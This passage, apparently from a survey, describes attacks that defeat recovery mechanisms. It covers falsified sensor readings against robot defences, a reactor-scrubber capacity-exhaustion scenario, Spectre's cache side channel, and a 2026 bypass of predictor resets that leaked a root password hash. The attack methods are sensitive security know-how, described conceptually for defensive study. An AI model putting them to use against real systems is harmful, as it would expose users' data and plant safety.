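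The second robot was a humanoid walking three metres. When it had no defence, 30 of the 40 attacks stopped it. Benaharon and colleagues ran each of these 30 attacks three times with the defence in place, and the robot reached its goal in 11 of the 90 runs.

The other ten attacks did not stop the undefended robot, but with the defence running, the robot reached its goal in only 14 of 30 runs under these attacks. The defence caused no failures in eight runs without an attack, so its reaction to the attacks may have caused the failures. However, each attack was run only once without the defence, so some of the ten may have failed by chance in that run.

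The humanoid's defender also had trouble with thresholds. Attackers falsified the robot's tilt readings gradually, so the early false values passed the filter. The defender lowered the largest accepted tilt from 0.35 to 0.22 radians, and the robot then reached its goal in two of three runs. A later attacker falsified the rotation speed instead and kept the error below the defender's separate limit for it.

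These results come from one sequence of eight generations per robot, on simple tasks, so the success rates would probably differ in other settings. They can't be compared directly with DeLorean's, because some attackers of the humanoid could send motor commands as well as false readings. But they show that a perfect score against earlier attacks is weak evidence that a recovery rule will hold against an attacker who can read it.

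#### When recovery makes things worse

A correct and timely switch can still be dangerous if the attacker has manipulated the system's state beforehand. *RISK* (2026) describes a chemical reactor connected to a scrubber that neutralises the reactor's toxic gases. The two share cooling and neutralising capacity. The attacker slowly increases the supply of reactants and slightly reduces the cooling, using commands the plant accepts as legitimate.

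The plant detects the attack, blocks the attacker and hands control to an operator, who follows the normal procedure of increasing the cooling and venting gas to the scrubber. By then too little shared capacity remains to complete the procedure safely, and toxic gas can escape. Recovery needs to start before the attacker has used up that capacity, which may be before any alarm based on the reactor alone would sound.

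An attacker may also be able to interfere with the recovery itself. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) models a manufacturing system as a set of states and looks for a path from the point of detection to a region where the attacker can no longer interfere, without exposing the system to further attacks. If the attacker can interfere with every path, no safe recovery exists, however quickly the system detects the attack. The operator can check this in advance because it depends on the system's layout rather than on a particular attack.

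### Correct results that leave traces

Processors routinely recover from bad predictions. When a program reaches a branch, a point where the next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived from memory yet, the processor predicts which path the program will take. It saves its current state and continues along that path. If the prediction is wrong, it restores the saved state and takes the other path.

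This fallback is close to ideal because the processor checks every guess, the program's results are always correct, and a wrong guess takes about as long as waiting for the value would have. Designers had assumed that wrong guesses did not affect security.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that this assumption was wrong, because restoring the saved state does not restore the processor's cache. If the processor used a secret value on the wrong path, the data it loaded into the cache can depend on that secret. The attacker never sees the discarded result, but can work out the secret by measuring which data now loads quickly.

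Branch predictors base their predictions on past behaviour, so the attacker first supplies many ordinary inputs that pass a safety check. The processor then predicts that the check will pass and continues before the check has finished. When the attacker supplies an input that should fail, the processor starts down the wrong path. It discards this work once the check fails, but the trace in the cache remains.

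Kocher and colleagues confirmed the problem on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based processors from Samsung and Qualcomm. Their attacks could read a victim program's entire memory, and a web page's code could read data from the browser process running it. A bound on running time and a proof that every program gives the right answer would both have held throughout, because neither covers what other programs can observe. To rule out this attack, a theorem would need to show that discarded work has no effect an attacker can measure.

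One common defence is a reset, which clears or isolates the predictor's memory so that an attacker's earlier training of it no longer affects predictions. In August 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced an attack by Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan on this defence. Gordon (2026) explains in *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* that there is always a short gap between the reset and the next prediction. Processors regularly interrupt their work for small routine tasks, and a task that runs during the gap can contaminate the predictor again, so the attacker only has to influence when the interruption happens.

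One AMD defence left a gap of only two instructions, and the attack still worked. On a current Linux system, Trujillo and Yan could read protected memory at about five bytes a second and copied the file containing the system's root password hash in half of their attempts. The proofs for caching algorithms that reset at each phase do not have this gap because they treat the reset and the next decision as consecutive steps, but software that implements these algorithms may have one.

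Trujillo and Yan suggest clearing the predictor a second time, after each interruption. This looks workable on AMD processors but could help the attacker on Intel processors. The attack works only if the interruption leaves the predictor in the same state every time, whatever that state is, and clearing it again might make the state more consistent. Newer Intel processors have a dedicated instruction that appears to help. Blocking interruptions during the gap would also stop the attack, but would probably slow the processor too much.
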